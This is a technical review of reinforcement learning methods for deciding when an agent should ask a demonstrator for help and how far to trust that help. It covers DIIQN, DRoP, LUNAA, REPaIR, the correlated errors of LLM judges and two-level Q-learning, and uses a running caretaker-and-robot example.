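So an agent's own visits make it less likely to ask, and the adviser's visits make it more likely to answer. As with Price and Boutilier, experience counts for or against the guidance depending on whose experience it is. (A second version of the method also takes into account how much the choice of action matters. It replaces log₂ n with √n times the difference between the adviser's highest and lowest Q-values in the state.)

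The experiments used simulated football, with three learning attackers against a goalkeeper that ran the policy of the 2012 RoboCup champions. Each agent could receive advice up to 1,000 times and give it up to 1,000 times. The version with Q-values scored significantly more often than agents without advice from about episode 1,400 until training ended at episode 5,000, and used less than 40% of its allowance. An older method, in which a teacher gives advice whenever its own Q-values differ enough, did worse than no advice between roughly episodes 100 and 750, the period in which it used up its whole allowance. The teachers were beginners too, and their Q-values were still unreliable. This is further evidence for relying less on early Q-values, as DIIQN does.

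The agent that asks for advice does not assess it. According to *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it follows a single piece of advice exactly and takes a majority vote if there are several. Only the adviser does any screening, using a count that da Silva and colleagues themselves call "a very coarse estimation of the policy quality". They also assume that the agents share a goal, and leave self-interested advisers to future work.

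An agent can also measure unfamiliarity without counting visits. Chernova and Veloso's driving agent considers a state unfamiliar if its distance from the nearest demonstration is more than three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. A second threshold deals with ambiguous states, where the demonstrator took different actions in similar situations. The agent sets this threshold separately for each boundary between actions, using the average confidence of the predictions it got wrong on held-back data. It finished learning after 504 demonstrations, while a version with one hand-picked threshold needed 1,008 and still collided more often.

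Inconsistent teaching also makes the agent ask the teacher for help, even when there is nothing to learn. If the teacher passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and both are correct, further answers will keep the agent uncertain.

### Asking because the advice is new

Visit counts are of little use in a video game, where the same screen may never come up twice. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) replaces them with random network distillation, which starts with two randomly initialized neural networks and trains one to reproduce the output of the other, which stays fixed. The error is large for unfamiliar states and shrinks for states like those in the training data, so it measures novelty. The agent asks for advice with a probability proportional to this error, capped at 1.

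Earlier methods trained the second network on all the states the agent learned from. Ilhan and colleagues train it only on states in which the agent received advice, so it measures how new the *advice* would be.

One experiment compared ways for an agent to decide when to ask a teacher for advice. In a small grid world, the teacher advised the shortest path but became available only after 25,000 of 100,000 steps. By then, agents learning alone had often settled on a poor policy, because random exploration rarely reached the goal. Agents that asked based on their own uncertainty or the novelty of states failed to learn from the teacher, because their uncertainty was already low and they had already visited every state. The agent that tracked the novelty of advice did learn from the teacher, since all the advice was still new.

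The advantage was smaller when the teacher was available from the start. With 50,000 pieces of advice across the five MinAtar games, advice novelty finished 20% above a simple rule of asking constantly until the allowance ran out, and state novelty finished 17% above it. With 250,000 pieces, advice novelty finished 17% above the simple rule and asking at random finished 16% above.

More advice can also make learning worse. In the grid world, the agent that constantly asked for advice did reasonably well with an allowance of 5,000, but its performance collapsed with 50,000. It spent half of the training following the teacher and got too little experience of where its own choices led. An inexperienced agent may therefore need to make some decisions itself, even when the teacher is always right.

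### Predictable demonstrators and successful ones

The teachers in these experiments were competent, so the agents didn't have to judge the advice. Two methods by Zhaodong Wang and Matthew Taylor do try to assess demonstrations, and they differ in where the assessment comes from.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations* (Wang and Taylor, 2017) introduced CHAT, which trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action in each state and assign a confidence to each prediction. When the agent consults the classifier, it takes the predicted action only if the confidence is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.8. The probability of consulting the classifier starts near 1 and falls on a schedule. The agent's rewards affect neither the classifier nor the threshold.

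In Keepaway, a game in which three simulated footballers try to keep the ball from two opponents, a human novice's demonstrations helped CHAT about as much as skilled players' did. They raised the agent's initial performance by 3.49, compared with 3.42 and 3.37 for two sets of skilled human demonstrations, even though the novice kept the ball for only 7.5 seconds on average, against more than 10 for skilled play. A predecessor without the confidence threshold gained only 1.44 from the novice. Wang and Taylor's explanation is that CHAT gives less weight to actions the classifier is unsure about. That may be right, but the classifier predicted the novice's actions slightly more accurately than the skilled players', so the novice can't have been very erratic.

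CHAT's confidence measures how predictable a demonstrator is, not whether the demonstrator is right. The caretaker is perfectly predictable at the junction, so CHAT would pass on the caretaker's mistake at full strength until the schedule phased it out.

DRoP, from Wang and Taylor (2018), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reuse of Prior Knowledge*, adds the missing evidence. For each state, the agent keeps one running score for the demonstrator's suggestions and another for its own policy. When it has acted on one of them, it updates that source's score C(s) using the reward r and the score of the next state s′:

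C(s) ← (1 − α) · C(s) + α · [r + γ · C(s′)]

α sets the speed of the update. The most successful version also multiplies the demonstrator's α by the classifier's confidence, so predictability affects how fast the score changes and rewards determine its final value.

The agent normally follows the source with the higher score. One time in ten it picks a source at random, choosing the demonstrator with probability

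(tanh p + 1) / (tanh p + tanh q + 2)

where p and q are the demonstrator's score and the agent's own, each divided by the larger of the two in absolute size.

Wang and Taylor tested DRoP with five sets of demonstrations in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An agent that learned without demonstrations scored 951.

| Demonstrator's average score | DRoP's final score | Share of actions from the demonstrator |
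|---|---|---|
| 15 (random actions) | 942 | 2% |
| 217 | 1,453 | 12% |
| 435 | 1,765 | 17% |
| 613 | 2,080 | 21% |
| 821 | 2,411 | 32% |

CHAT reached 1,766 with the best set. The difference between DRoP and CHAT was much larger when the agents received all five sets at once. DRoP scored 2,286 and took 23% of its actions from the best demonstrator, while CHAT scored 983, hardly better than learning alone.

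The 2% for random demonstrations is close to the lowest share that the rule allows. The formula above never falls below 0.12, however bad the demonstrator's score, and a tenth of that is 1.2%. So the agent had practically stopped choosing the random demonstrator on merit. Learning this did little harm, since the agent's initial score was only 5 points lower than without demonstrations. In a task where one bad action wrecks the robot, the same trial could do much more harm.

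DRoP also asks for more demonstrations when the demonstrator's score is low. In a version of the video game Mario, the agent requested 20 more actions from a human expert whenever the demonstrator's score around the current state was below average. The expert spent 348 seconds demonstrating instead of 623, and the agent's final score was 1,736, compared with 1,684 for ordinary demonstrations. So an agent can follow a demonstrator less and still ask for more demonstrations in the same state.

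### How good the agent is and how well it can judge

The two uses of the training count conflict because the count is a proxy for both how good the agent's policy is, which determines how much help it needs, and how well it can judge the demonstrator. Both tend to improve with training, so a beginner needs the most help but is also the least able to tell whether the demonstrator is reliable.

An agent's skill at a task can also differ from its ability to judge a demonstrator. A robot that can't yet park itself may be able to use its charging light to check whether the caretaker has parked it correctly. Conversely, a robot that has gone left at the junction a thousand times may have an excellent policy but no information about the right corridor, so it can't judge a demonstrator who goes right.

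A simple formula separates judgement from need:

trust = w × assessed quality + (1 − w) × prior trust

Here w is how well the agent can judge the demonstrator in this state, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The assessed quality comes from the agent's own comparison, and the prior trust is how much the agent trusted the demonstrator beforehand, perhaps based on the demonstrator's record elsewhere. This is an illustration, not a published algorithm. Suppose the assessed quality is 0.12, which DIIQN's sigmoid gives when the demonstrator's action looks worse by 2.

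| Ability to judge, w | Prior trust 0 | Prior trust 0.8 | Prior trust 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With a prior trust of 0.8, the agent mostly believes the demonstrator at first and relies more on its own assessment as its judgement improves. With a prior of 0, the formula reduces to w times the assessed quality, which is DIIQN's weight before the inference score caps it, with the logarithmic count discount as w. An agent that follows every answer exactly behaves as if the prior were 1 and w stayed at 0. Much of the apparent disagreement about counts is therefore about how far to trust a demonstrator before there is any evidence.

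Both extremes are defensible where they were used. DIIQN relies on guessed actions and borrowed rewards, which justifies starting trust at zero. Starting at one makes sense when the teacher knows the shortest path, as in Ilhan and colleagues' grid world. Setting the prior is harder when the demonstrator's quality is unknown, because it needs some other basis. The caretaker's good record in the south wing is some evidence of reliability in the new wing, but not much if the new wing was rebuilt last month.

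How much influence the guidance should have depends on the agent's need for help as well as its trust in the demonstrator. In the first section, the caretaker's bias was 0 in half the states and 4 in the other half, and the best single weight for the caretaker's guidance was 0.31 when the robot's own variance was 4. If the robot knows almost nothing and its variance is 100, the same formula gives 100/109, or 0.92, although the robot trusts the caretaker no more than before. A beginner may therefore be right to follow a demonstrator it seriously doubts, provided that mistakes are tolerable.

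Researchers studying advice reuse have tried a similar separation. In Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent trains a network to imitate the advice it has received, so that it can reuse the advice without asking again. To estimate the network's uncertainty in a given state, the agent runs it several times with random parts switched off, and reuses the advice only if the outputs barely vary. Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a separate measure of the agent's uncertainty about its own value estimates. The agent uses this measure to decide when to ask the teacher, and the imitating network's uncertainty to decide when to reuse old advice.

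The separation made no significant difference in five Atari games, although Sahir and colleagues report that they had expected an improvement. But the result provides little evidence about demonstrators who make mistakes, because all the teachers were competent and the second quantity is how well the agent remembers the teacher, not how well it can judge whether the teacher is right.

Their scores in Q*bert also show that an early assessment can mislead. In the middle third of training, agents that collected and reused advice in this way averaged 660 points, against 1,709 for agents without advice. By the end, the advised agents had reached 3,654 and the others 2,679. An agent that judged the teacher by its own score halfway through training would have dismissed it just before the advice proved useful.

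### When a high count is misleading

The formula only works if w reflects the agent's actual ability to judge, and a training count can greatly overstate that ability. Repetition averages out random noise, but it doesn't remove an error that is the same every time. Suppose a single try gives the robot an estimate with a variance of 4, so the average of 100 tries has a variance of 0.04. An unbiased caretaker with a variance of 1 should then get a weight of 0.04/1.04, or about 4%. But if something in the training pushes all of the robot's targets off by 2, its squared error after the same 100 tries is 4.04, and the best weight on the caretaker is 4.04/5.04, or about 80%.

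DIIQN's borrowed rewards could produce this kind of error. Ordinary learning can too, because a Q-value is trained towards other Q-values, which may also be wrong. The agents that ignored the late teacher had trained for thousands of steps while hardly ever finding the goal. They ignored the teacher because their estimates had settled, which they used as the criterion for not needing help.

Generalisation can also make an agent wrongly confident, because a neural network applies what it learns in one state to others that look similar, even if they differ in some small but decisive way. After Chernova and Veloso's driving agent had stopped asking for help, it still spent 1.9% of its time in contact with other cars, typically because it had changed lanes too close to one. It was confident in those states, so it would not have asked for help. The collisions stopped only when the teacher could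 correct actions the agent had already taken. This took 703 demonstrations in all, and corrections made up 73% of the last 100. The teacher was one of the two researchers and an expert at the task, and a teacher who shared the agent's mistake would not have corrected it.

Finally, the environment can change. The football agents in da Silva and colleagues' experiments learned alongside teammates whose behaviour kept shifting, so what they learned from early visits to a state went out of date. Similarly, the caretaker has walked past the junction thousands of times, but mostly before someone removed the door. By the visit-count rule, the caretaker should still almost always offer advice there and almost never ask for any.

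A count can allow for such changes if old visits gradually lose weight. Ilhan and colleagues' novelty measure does this to some extent as a by-product. Its network trains on one piece of advice at a time and partly forgets states that haven't come up for a while, so the agent occasionally asks about them again. Asking again helps only if the teacher knows about the change, and the caretaker doesn't.

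## What does disagreement reveal about unreliable guidance?

A caretaker who never noticed that the door was gone will give the same answer however often the robot asks, so the robot needs another sign that the answer is wrong. Most methods look for that sign in a disagreement, and it matters a lot who disagrees with whom.

| Disagreement | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent against demonstrator | At least one is wrong, if only one action is best | Which one |
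| The agent's own models against each other | The agent knows too little about this state | Whether the demonstrator knows more |
| An adviser against their earlier advice | The adviser slips, guesses or has changed their mind | A mistake the adviser makes every time |
| Advisers against one another | Some of them are wrong | Who is wrong, and any mistake they all make |

DIIQN's value gap measures disagreement between agent and demonstrator, but how informative that disagreement is depends on how good the agent's own judgement is. Suppose there are two actions, the caretaker picks the better one 80% of the time, and the robot's errors are independent of the caretaker's. If the robot is only guessing, the chance that the caretaker is right stays at 80% when they disagree. If the robot is also right 80% of the time, that chance drops to 50%, and if the robot is right 95% of the time, it drops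 to 17%.

### When the agent's own models disagree

An agent can roughly gauge how reliable its own judgement is by comparing several value estimates. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018), Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues used this comparison to decide when an agent should ask a demonstrator for help. They tried two measures of uncertainty.

One measure uses a network with ten output "heads", which start from different random weights and each produce a full set of Q-values. A softmax turns each head's Q-values into probabilities π₁ to π₁₀, by taking the exponential of each value and dividing by the sum. The uncertainty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of these distributions:

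U = H(average of the πₖ) − average of the H(πₖ)

H is the entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose there are two heads and two actions. If one head gives the values (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), U is 0.111. If they give (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), U is 0.00125, almost 90 times smaller. The heads rate different actions highest in both cases, so a simple vote would treat the cases alike. But in the second case the choice hardly matters, so a question would be wasted.

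The other measure uses a "noisy" network, whose last layer has random weights with learned means and variances. If φ(s) stands for the inputs to that layer, the variance of an action's Q-value is

Var[Q(s, a)] = φ(s)ᵀ Σ φ(s) + σ²

where Σ holds the variances of the action's weights and σ² is the variance of its constant term. The agent uses the variance of the action it currently rates highest.

With either measure, the agent asks for demonstrations when its current uncertainty ranks high enough compared with that of its recent steps. It then receives five demonstrated actions in a row, and its training loss pushes each of them above the alternatives by a fixed margin. The next table gives the median number of training steps that agents needed to solve four standard control tasks. The agents in the "random" columns asked at random moments.

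| Task | Heads: no help | Heads: random | Heads: uncertain | Noisy: no help | Noisy: random | Noisy: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 8,000 | 7,500 | 7,000 | 13,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Acrobot | 57,000 | 31,000 | 25,000 | 114,000 | 55,000 | 8,000 |
| Mountain Car | 210,000 | 100,000 | 85,000 | 190,000 | 170,000 | 230,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 260,000 | 217,500 | 205,000 | 355,000 | 160,000 | 47,500 |

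Asking for help when uncertain was the fastest in seven of the eight comparisons. But with the ten heads, most of the gain came from asking at all, and choosing when to ask added little. The noisy network produced the largest gains and the one failure, in Mountain Car, where asking when uncertain was slower than having no help.

Neither measure contains any information about the demonstrator. Chen and colleagues also let all ten heads train on the same data, so a misleading demonstration reaches every head and can make them agree on the wrong action. The agent would then stop asking because it would no longer be uncertain.

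Experiments in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, compared different demonstrators. One was an otherwise perfect player that made a random move 40% of the time, and another was a half-trained player with a steady but mediocre policy. The agent that asked when uncertain ended close to the level it reached with a perfect demonstrator when it learned from the mediocre player, but clearly lower when it learned from the erratic one. Random errors cancelled out across the 100 simulated experts, but that requires many answers to the same question, and in Lunar Lander the agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice. A random move can also end the game at once. The mediocre player's habits, by contrast, could be corrected by the agent's reward.

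Later methods changed what the agent measures and what it asks for. EARLY, which *Robot Policy Transfer with Online Demonstrations* (2025) builds on, measures how far each value estimate in an episode is from the reward and estimate that follow it, and requests a whole demonstration when the average error is high. The agent in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) waits until an episode ends, then asks a crowd about only its most uncertain actions. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and appears as disagreement between heads, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment. If a lift in the building arrives at random times, well-trained heads will agree that the trip time varies, and asking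 the caretaker won't make it vary any less. EARLY's error would stay high, since each trip differs from the estimate.

Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, went further and used internal disagreement to choose between the demonstrator's action and the agent's own. Their method, EDGE, gives each action a cautious score:

score = lowest estimate − κ · (highest estimate − lowest estimate)

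The agent then follows the demonstrator with probability σ((demonstrator's score − own score)/τ), where σ is the sigmoid and κ and τ are settings. Suppose two critics value the demonstrator's action at 10 and 14 and the agent's own at 11 and 12. With κ = 1, the demonstrator's score is 6 and the agent's is 10. With τ = 2, the agent follows the demonstrator 12% of the time, although the demonstrator's action has the higher average value.

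The random choice keeps the agent trying its own action even where the demonstrator's looks better. A rival method, IBRL, always takes the action with the higher estimated value, so in those cases the agent collects no new data on its own action and its estimate of that action becomes outdated. In a tank-filling task where the demonstrator was nearly as good as an agent trained alone, IBRL scored slightly below that agent (239.4 against 243.1).

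EDGE still depends heavily on the demonstrator. In a flight task, an agent without help scored −6,099, while EDGE scored 9,409 with a normal controller as its demonstrator. When the experimenters mistuned the controller, EDGE scored −4,745, losing more than 90% of the benefit. None of the five methods Berthelot and colleagues compared was best on every task.

### Counting an adviser's contradictions

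Comparing an adviser's answers with one another requires no knowledge of the task. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, turned this into a formula for feedback that labels each action "right" or "wrong". Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a state, and C is the assumed probability that a label is correct. The probability that the action is optimal is then

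C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Each "right" label multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 if C is 0.8 and 1.5 if C is 0.6. Three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones therefore give odds of 64 to 1 if C is 0.8, but only about 3.4 to 1 if C is 0.6.

| Net labels Δ | C = 0.55 | C = 0.6 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.999999 |

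If only one action can be optimal, labels on the other actions also count. The agent multiplies the resulting probabilities by those from its own experience and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the robot's trips give a 70% probability that the left corridor is better, and the caretaker has labelled "right" as correct three times. With C = 0.8, the combined probability for the right corridor is 96.5%. The left corridor would remain the more probable choice only if the robot's own experience gave it a probability above 98.5%.

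Fixing C in advance wastes some of the evidence. An action with 53 favourable labels and 50 unfavourable ones has a Δ of 3, the same as an action with three favourable labels and no others. But someone who is right 80% of the time would hardly ever split 103 labels so evenly. The split suggests that C is close to 0.5 in that state, and the formula cannot take this into account.

The formula also assumes that the person knows the correct answer and that noise sometimes garbles the message. If so, Griffith and colleagues argue, enough feedback will eventually lead the agent to the optimal policy, as long as C isn't 0.5. The caretaker doesn't fit this assumption. The formula would turn ten labels in favour of the right corridor into odds of about a million to one, even though they all come from one mistaken belief about a door and the last nine add almost no information to the first.

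Griffith and colleagues tested the method, called Advise, in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher whose errors were random. It did best in six of eight comparisons with three older methods. They also tested wrong values of C when the true value was 0.8. Assuming 0.55 removed most of the benefit, while assuming 1.0 made learning faster in both games. They still warn that an overestimate can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, later replaced the table of labels with a neural network that treats an action's true quality as a hidden variable behind the labels, so the method can be used where states don't repeat.

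### Three warning signs in LUNAA

An adviser may be consistent in one state and erratic in another, so it makes sense to measure consistency separately for each state. *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) introduced LUNAA, which does this and adds two more signals, for settings where people tell a robot which action to take.

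*Consistency* looks at the last ten pieces of advice in a state. If N of them are stored and n recommend the action in question, the score is

c = max(0, (n/N − 0.5) / 0.5)

If eight out of ten pieces of advice are identical, the score is 0.6, and if five or fewer are identical, it is 0. A single piece of advice scores 1 because there is no other advice yet for it to contradict.

*Retrospective optimality* compares rewards. For each piece of advice, the agent remembers the highest total reward of any episode in which it received that advice. The score places this number on a scale from the lowest such total to the highest:

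o = (R(s, a) − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

*Behavioural cues* are signs of hesitation. The agent converts the person's response time into a number between 0 (slow) and 1 (fast), does the same with the amount of facial movement, and combines the two into a score b.

The trust in the advice is the smallest of the three scores, min(c, o, b), so one bad score is enough to lower it. But at the junction, all three would be high. The caretaker always recommends the right-hand corridor, so c is 1. The mistake adds only one move, so if the robot's worst trip had a total of −20, following the advice would score (13 + 20)/(14 + 20), or 0.97. The caretaker also answers without hesitation, so b would be high. The trust would be about 0.97, even though the advice is wrong every time.

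LUNAA has a fallback for such cases, which is a "self-confidence" that rises with the number of episodes and is the same in every state. The agent computes

β = max(1 − trust, self-confidence)

and rejects a piece of advice with probability β. When nobody is advising, the agent can still follow a learned model of what the person would have said. Here the publication contradicts itself. Equation 13 gives β as the probability of following the model, while Algorithm 1 uses 1 − β. With a trust of 0.6 and a self-confidence of 0.2, β is 0.4, so the agent would follow the model 40% of the time by the equation and 60% by the algorithm. The algorithm must be the intended version, because under the equation less trust would mean more obedience.

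### An adviser who is wrong every time

Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA in a 4 × 5 grid with a goal worth 100 and a fire worth −100. A simulated adviser gave advice for the first 20 episodes and was right on every square except one. The baseline method used only the rising self-confidence, so its trust in advice fell at the same rate in every state.

When the adviser picked a random wrong action on the one square where its advice was bad, LUNAA with consistency and retrospective optimality learned significantly faster than both the baseline and an agent without advice. When the adviser always said "up" on that square, LUNAA was no faster than the baseline (p = 0.605), and both were significantly slower than the agent without advice. Repeating the same mistake on one square slowed learning more than correct advice on all the others sped it up.

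The formula for β explains why LUNAA and the baseline performed equally well. If the advice is consistent and its reward score is high, 1 − trust is close to 0 and β is just the self-confidence, as in the baseline. The reward score didn't drop despite the mistake because it depends on the best episode, so an agent that takes the wrong step and then recovers still gives the advice a high score. The printed algorithm is also flawed because it stores each piece of advice before deciding whether to reject it. An episode that went well because the agent ignored the advice would then count in the advice's favour.

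With behavioural cues added, LUNAA learned faster than all the alternatives, even with the consistent adviser. But these cues were simulated, and they correctly indicated whether the advice was wrong in 95% of cases, so the agent was almost given the answer. When half of the wrong advice came with signs of certainty, learning was slower than without advice.

In the first part of the sorting study, 28 people advised a robot that had to put objects into boxes by weight. They couldn't see the weights, but the objects were blue or orange and the boxes had matching labels, so many people advised sorting by colour. Participants' advice on approaching and grasping the objects was much better. When the robot learned from recordings of this advice, LUNAA without behavioural cues was significantly faster than both the baseline and learning alone.

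This seems to contradict the result in the grid, since sorting by colour is also a consistent mistake. The likely explanation is that the robot's state included the weight on its arm but not the colour of the object. A person who always matched colours would sometimes put a heavy object in one box and sometimes in the other, which would look inconsistent from the robot's state. A misconception that depended only on weight would not have looked inconsistent.

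The response times were least useful where the experiment needed them most. People who received no feedback took a median of 1.60 seconds over sorting advice and 1.81 seconds over the rest, so they were slightly *faster* on the part they often got wrong. In a later task they knew that weight mattered but had to guess it for some unfamiliar objects. They took 2.56 seconds over those and 1.17 seconds over familiar ones. Hesitation therefore revealed the gaps in their knowledge that they were aware of. (Facial movement was a weaker signal, and the analysis had to leave out seven participants with beards.)

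Better detectors won't remove this limit. In *Are You Sure?*, Scherf, Gasche and colleagues (2024) recorded 27 people judging which of two fruits was heavier or which of two pictures had more dots. A classifier using response time, face, gaze, head movement and voice detected uncertainty with 72.5% accuracy, compared with 71.3% using response time alone and 69.6% for human observers. But the classifier was trained to predict whether people *said* they were uncertain, and *Are You Sure?* warns against equating this with being wrong.

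### Keeping, inverting or discarding feedback

An adviser who is always wrong would be very useful if the agent knew this, because the agent could reverse the advice. REPaIR, which Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz presented in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), tries to do this with right/wrong feedback. LUNAA's retrospective optimality is adapted from REPaIR's reward score.

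REPaIR sets its trust in positive feedback on an action to the best episode reward that followed, scaled to between 0 and 1. For negative feedback, trust is 1 minus that number, so criticism of an action that led to a high reward gets low trust. The agent keeps the feedback if trust reaches an upper threshold, inverts it if trust is at or below a lower one, and discards it in between.

Suppose the caretaker calls the left corridor wrong and the right one correct, and the robot has tried both. The left corridor led to the best total reward so far, so REPaIR gives the criticism a trust of 0 and turns it into praise. The praise for the right corridor has a trust of 0.97, which is above the upper threshold in all the published settings, so REPaIR keeps it. The robot now has positive feedback on both corridors and must choose between them using its own Q-values. This is an improvement, but it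 requires that the robot has already taken the left corridor and that the reward function is correct. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues state that without such additional information an agent cannot tell what behaviour its teacher really wants.

REPaIR was tested in a simulated task of placing objects in two bins, with correct feedback in anywhere from none to all of the states. It was combined with policy shaping at one fixed value of the trust setting, C, and compared with plain policy shaping at ten values of C. With correct feedback in 40% of states, REPaIR beat all ten. With correct feedback in every state, it beat six and lost to three. Combined with another feedback method, TAMER-W, it lost to six of ten settings when the feedback was perfect. The best results came from a trust setting that matched the true quality of the feedback, which a robot usually doesn't know.

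Feedback that is wrong in every state contains as much information as feedback that is right in every state, so a learner that could perfectly reverse wrong feedback would do equally well with both. REPaIR with policy shaping beat learning without feedback when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, but not when the proportion was lower, so it was better at ignoring wrong feedback than at reversing it. In a test on a real robot arm, whose camera often lost sight of the cup it had to grasp, REPaIR had the highest average score, but with five runs per method the difference was not significant (p = 0.44).

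### Agreement between advisers with the same blind spot

Asking a second caretaker looks like a way round all this. It works if the second caretaker makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

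p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two judges with error rates of 10% and 5% both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 2.5% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The maximum is 5%, when the worse judge also makes every mistake the better judge makes. Agreement hides these shared mistakes, which can become ten times as common without any change in either judge's error rate.

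A related formula gives the number of independent advisers that n correlated ones are worth, in terms of how precisely they estimate an average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of caretakers n grows, the effective number of independent caretakers approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of caretakers counts as at most two independent ones, for the same reason that averaging could not remove the shared bias b in the benchmark formula.

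Measured correlations between errors are often high enough to matter, and most of the recent measurements come from language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) prompted five models in two ways each, making ten judges of which of two answers was better. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 estimates of unknown quantities from different models were worth 1.65 independent estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the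 best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Choosing advisers from different backgrounds helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those from one company. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests on models' internal representations, pairing models from different families lowered one measure of error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it lowered the rate of shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between the pairs mattered more than whether the models came from different families.

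Advisers can sometimes expose a shared mistake by contradicting themselves. Gorbett and colleagues ask each judge about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which claim is true. In their example, two judges share ten errors in 100 such pairs. In six of them, both judges accept both claims, so the errors are visible. In the other four, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer. Judges trained to answer such pairs consistently contradict themselves less, so the test catches the fewest errors in the judges that appear most coherent. For example, a caretaker who wrongly says that the right corridor is shorter will also say that the left one is longer, and the test will miss the mistake.

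Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to measure how accurate they are and which mistakes they share. The trusted answers provide an outside check on the panel, as the reward did for REPaIR. Their results also show that a more independent panel isn't always more accurate. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models reached 93.3%, although their effective number was only 1.4.

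## How can an agent learn who is reliable in which situations?

Suppose the building also has a night porter. Every junction offers two ways to go. In the south wing, the caretaker picks the better way 90% of the time, while the porter guesses and is right 50% of the time. In the north wing, the porter is right 90% of the time and the caretaker guesses. Each wing has half of the junctions, and the two people's errors are independent.

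The two people are each right 70% of the time overall. A robot that keeps one trust weight per person will also be right 70% of the time, whatever the weights are. With two people and two options, the weights only determine whom the robot follows when they disagree, and favouring the caretaker loses as much accuracy in one wing as it gains in the other. A robot with a separate weight for each person in each wing will be right 90% of the time. On a route with five junctions in each wing, it has a 35% chance of making no mistakes, compared with at most 3% for the robot with one weight per person.

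The robot still has to find out who is good where, and what it can find out depends on the evidence it has.

### Learning whom to follow from rewards

The easiest case is an agent that receives a reward for its own actions. *Two-level Q-learning* (Li, Wei and Kudenko, 2019) gives such an agent two tables. The low-level table holds the usual Q-value of each action in each state. The high-level table holds a value for each demonstrator, and for the agent itself, in each state.

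At each step the agent picks the entry with the highest value in the current state, or occasionally a random one, and takes its action. It uses the reward to update that action's low-level value. It then copies the new value to the entry of every demonstrator who would have suggested the same action, and sets its own entry to the highest low-level value in that state. At the junction where left is worth 14 and right is worth 13, a trained robot would have 13 for the caretaker, who says "right", and 14 for itself.

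The agent's own entry is a maximum, so a demonstrator who gives the same advice every time can at best tie with it. The demonstrators therefore matter mostly at the beginning, when all the values are zero and the agent picks among them at random. That phase lasts a while if the only reward is at the end of a maze. The high-level table contains nothing that the agent couldn't work out from the low-level table and the demonstrators' suggestions, so it mainly makes exploration better informed.

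Li and colleagues tested this in a maze of 30 × 10 squares with three simulated experts. Each expert chose the best move 90% of the time in one third of the maze and moved at random in the rest. The agent learned faster than one without demonstrations, and also faster than one using CHAT, the method that trusts predictable demonstrators. It improved with each expert added, even though more experts meant more contradictions. (CHAT was built for a single demonstrator. When the experts disagreed, it chose an action at random, in proportion to the number of experts behind it.)

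In a second task, the agent had to visit flags of three colours, and each expert cared about only one colour. The experts could therefore recommend three different moves from the same square without any of them being wrong. Adding the third expert helped much more than adding the second, because with only two experts the advice left out one colour.

*Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) points out two weaknesses. A demonstrator's value in the high-level table is the value of taking one suggested action and then following the agent's own policy, which is poor at first. A good suggestion can therefore get a low value because of the agent's later mistakes. The agent also starts with no evidence about any demonstrator and can take a long time to collect it.

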